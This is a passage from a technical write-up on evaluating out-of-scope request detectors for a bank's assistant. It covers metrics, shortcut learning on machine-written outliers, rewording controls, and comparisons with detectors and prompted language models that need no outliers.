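AUROC avoids this problem, but it does not measure whether the classifier still assigns valid requests to the right class. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) gives an extreme example of why that matters. The researchers trained BERT on ten examples per intent from television dialogues and flagged messages on which five training runs disagreed. BERT's F1 for novelties was 49.4%, compared with 35.1% for a prompted 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but it handled 10.5% of in-scope messages correctly, compared with 41.2% for DeepSeek-R1. One useful figure for the bank is therefore the share of all valid requests that the assistant both accepts and classifies correctly.

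Small differences may also be due to chance. Rodrigues and Vas checked for this by drawing 10,000 random samples from their test items, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference each time. RoBERTa's overall accuracy on CLINC150 was 0.6 points higher than Claude's, but the 95% interval ran from −0.4 to +1.7. This method accounts for chance in which requests are in the test but not for variation between training runs, so the bank should also train each detector several times.

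### Has the detector learned to recognize machine writing?

If customers wrote all the in-scope requests and a language model wrote all the outliers, authorship predicts the label perfectly during training. A detector that relies on this cue will miss novel requests that people write. It will also flag a valid request that a customer drafted with a chatbot.

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, provide indirect evidence that the cue is easy to learn. They measured the cosine distance between a network's representations of texts, which ranges from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). The average was 0.30 between two machine-written texts, 0.47 between two human-written texts, and 1.60 between a machine-written text and a human-written one. They then trained detectors to treat machine-written text as in-scope and everything else as novel, and reached an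 AUROC of 98.3%.

If generated outliers form a similarly tight group, a bank's detector could simply draw a boundary around that group. A customer's question about mortgages and a valid balance request would both fall outside it, and the detector would accept both.

The evidence is indirect because Zeng and colleagues were trying to identify machine writing, and their network had already been trained to pull similar texts together and push others apart (contrastive training). The pattern also weakened on a second dataset, whose texts had been changed to fool detectors of machine writing. There, the average distance was smaller between human and machine text (0.79) than between two human texts (0.87). Short bank requests may also contain fewer traces of their author than longer texts.

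*When Hard Negatives Hurt* comes closer to showing that a model uses the shortcut. It studied a search system trained on both real and generated irrelevant texts. Early in training, each generated text had about 1.3 times as much weight in the loss as a real one. Late in training, it had less than 0.5% as much, because the system had learned to reject generated texts while real ones remained difficult. Adding generated texts to the real ones lowered search quality on three of four benchmarks, by up to 3.6 points.

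About 24% of the generated texts also fell into clusters that contained only generated text. Some of these texts were vague or off-topic, so authorship only partly explains the clustering. The bank could look for the same warning sign by including a few real outliers in training. If the loss falls almost to zero on generated outliers but stays high on real ones, the detector has probably learned a feature that only the generated ones share.

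The detectors that Abbas and colleagues trained may have relied partly on whether a person or a language model wrote the text. Authorship can't have been the only cue, because the detectors caught every mathematics problem in the main test, and people wrote those problems. But the detector for film reviews accepted 10.2% of the reviews when trained on generated ones and less than 0.1% when trained on real ones. Llama's reviews may have differed from real ones in content, style or both, and the main experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

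### Rewording valid requests as a control

A more direct check is to have the generator reword in-scope requests without changing what they ask for. It might change "lost my card on the bus, help" to "I lost my card on the bus. Could you please help me?" The request is still in scope, so a good detector should accept it. Suppose the bank's detector flags 10 of 200 original requests and 62 of the 200 reworded ones. Rewording alone has then raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 31%.

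Someone has to check that each reworded request still means the same thing. The bank should also have a few people reword some of the requests. If their versions cause just as many false alarms, the detector is probably reacting to unfamiliar style rather than to machine writing in particular.

A low false alarm rate on requests reworded by a language model does not completely rule out that the detector relies on traces of machine writing. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, distinguishes who supplied a text's content from who chose its wording. A reworded request has human content and machine wording, so it may contain fewer traces of the model than an outlier the model wrote from scratch. The model that wrote the outliers should therefore also write some in-scope requests from scratch, and staff can check that these are in scope.

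The closest published version of this control is in fake-news detection. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on real news written by people and on fake news, half of it written by ChatGPT, so every machine-written story in the training data was fake. On celebrity news, the detectors caught 98% to 100% of ChatGPT's fake stories but only 56% to 78% of those written by people. When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase real stories, the detectors often classified the paraphrases as fake and did much worse on them than on the originals.

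Training on paraphrased real news narrowed the gap. The bank could do the same by adding some reworded requests to its training data under their correct classes and setting others aside for the control. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar precaution for a safety classifier, whose developers make both harmful and harmless generated prompts resemble real ones in style.

Generated in-scope text can also make some detectors worse. In *AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024), adding it to small training sets lowered the average AUROC of LOF, which looks for texts in sparsely populated regions, from 70% to 62%, though it raised that of LUNAR, which compares each text with its neighbors, from 62% to 73%.

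Formal writing by people needs its own test. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that detectors of machine writing often flag polished human essays because these essays, like text from language models, are very predictable. One detector, set to a false alarm rate of 1%, flagged 56% of formal essays. A novelty detector that had learned to rely on predictability might likewise reject a carefully worded letter about a lost card.

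Rewording tests for only one shortcut. To look for others, *Narrow Decision Models* trains a classifier on surface features alone, such as length or the presence of a certain phrase. This classifier must not predict the labels better than chance, which the paper estimates by shuffling the labels. The paper also plants shortcuts to check that the test can find them. The bank could run this test on length, punctuation and capital letters, but it should leave out words about the subject, since "mortgage" is a legitimate reason to flag a request.

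### Comparing with methods that need no outliers

Even if training on outliers produces a real improvement over the same classifier trained without them, it may not be worth the effort if a different method does better. The main comparison by Abbas and colleagues, for example, did not include measuring distances between pretrained features or prompting a language model to judge each text.

Yang and colleagues tested both alternatives on five datasets, each with one category as the novelty. They compared GPT-4o with 18 detectors trained only on in-scope text, many of which used features from a pretrained OpenAI network. These are the AUROCs:

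| Dataset | Best of the 18 detectors | GPT-4o, given in-scope categories | GPT-4o, also given the novel category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.3% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| BBC News | 97.3% | 95.7% | 99.2% |
| IMDB reviews | 73.7% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| N24 News | 83.2% | 76.7% | 99.0% |
| SMS spam | 94.0% | 79.4% | 98.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o consistently outperforms the trained detectors, but this holds only when the prompt names the novel category, which a bank can't do for requests it has not anticipated. When the prompt named only the in-scope categories, GPT-4o did better on two of the five datasets. However, the first column uses the best detector for each dataset, which developers could not have identified without novel test examples.

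In the CoNAL experiments, BERT reached an average AUROC of 82.6% on held-out AG News topics with generated outliers. The best detector in the AG News test discussed above reached 92.3% without any outliers. The two tests differ in their held-out topics and training data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better features can help more than generated outliers.

Intent classifiers give similar reasons for caution. *DROID* includes a comparison with DA-ADB, which learns a boundary around each known intent and uses no outliers. The table gives average F1 scores, with novelties first and known intents second:

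| Dataset | Original mixing method, with outliers | DA-ADB, no outliers | DROID, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 84.7% / 80.8% | 89.8% / 84.5% | 95.9% / 93.7% |
| Banking77 | 71.7% / 76.9% | 79.3% / 80.5% | 94.1% / 87.4% |
| StackOverflow | 49.7% / 67.4% | 85.4% / 85.1% | 93.8% / 87.8% |

The original mixing method did worse than DA-ADB on every dataset. DROID did better than both, but it is unclear how much the outliers contributed, because DROID used stronger encoders and may have been trained on requests for the removed intents.

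Prompting a language model is not reliably better either. Castillo-López and colleagues tested several models on the television dialogues and on conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot. Every prompted model had a lower F1 for novelties than BERT trained without outliers. Sending DeepSeek-R1 only the messages BERT was uncertain about, with a shorter list of possible intents, worked best on the hospital conversations, raising F1 for novelties from 40.7% to 45.0% and in-scope accuracy from 50.4% to 91.7%. On the television dialogues, the same combination lowered F1 for novelties from 49.4% to 29.5%. These models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the bank should test a current model on its own requests.

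Hofmann and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that training on outliers can improve a detector that already has good features. They tested the same detector on the same pretrained features with and without outliers. Using general web text as outliers improved the average results for both summarization and translation, although the translation detector accepted more medical and legal texts. The comparison did not cover near-scope requests to an assistant.

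Training on outliers is also useful when the bank knows which novelties to expect and needs an immediate answer. In the tests by Rodrigues and Vas, Claude Haiku cost about 25 cents per 1,000 requests, so checking a million would cost about $250, but one call in twenty took nearly 1.8 seconds or more. If the bank can accept that delay on difficult requests, a small detector could handle the clear cases and pass the rest to a language model. Training on outliers would then be useful only if it improved the small detector's decisions about which requests to pass on.
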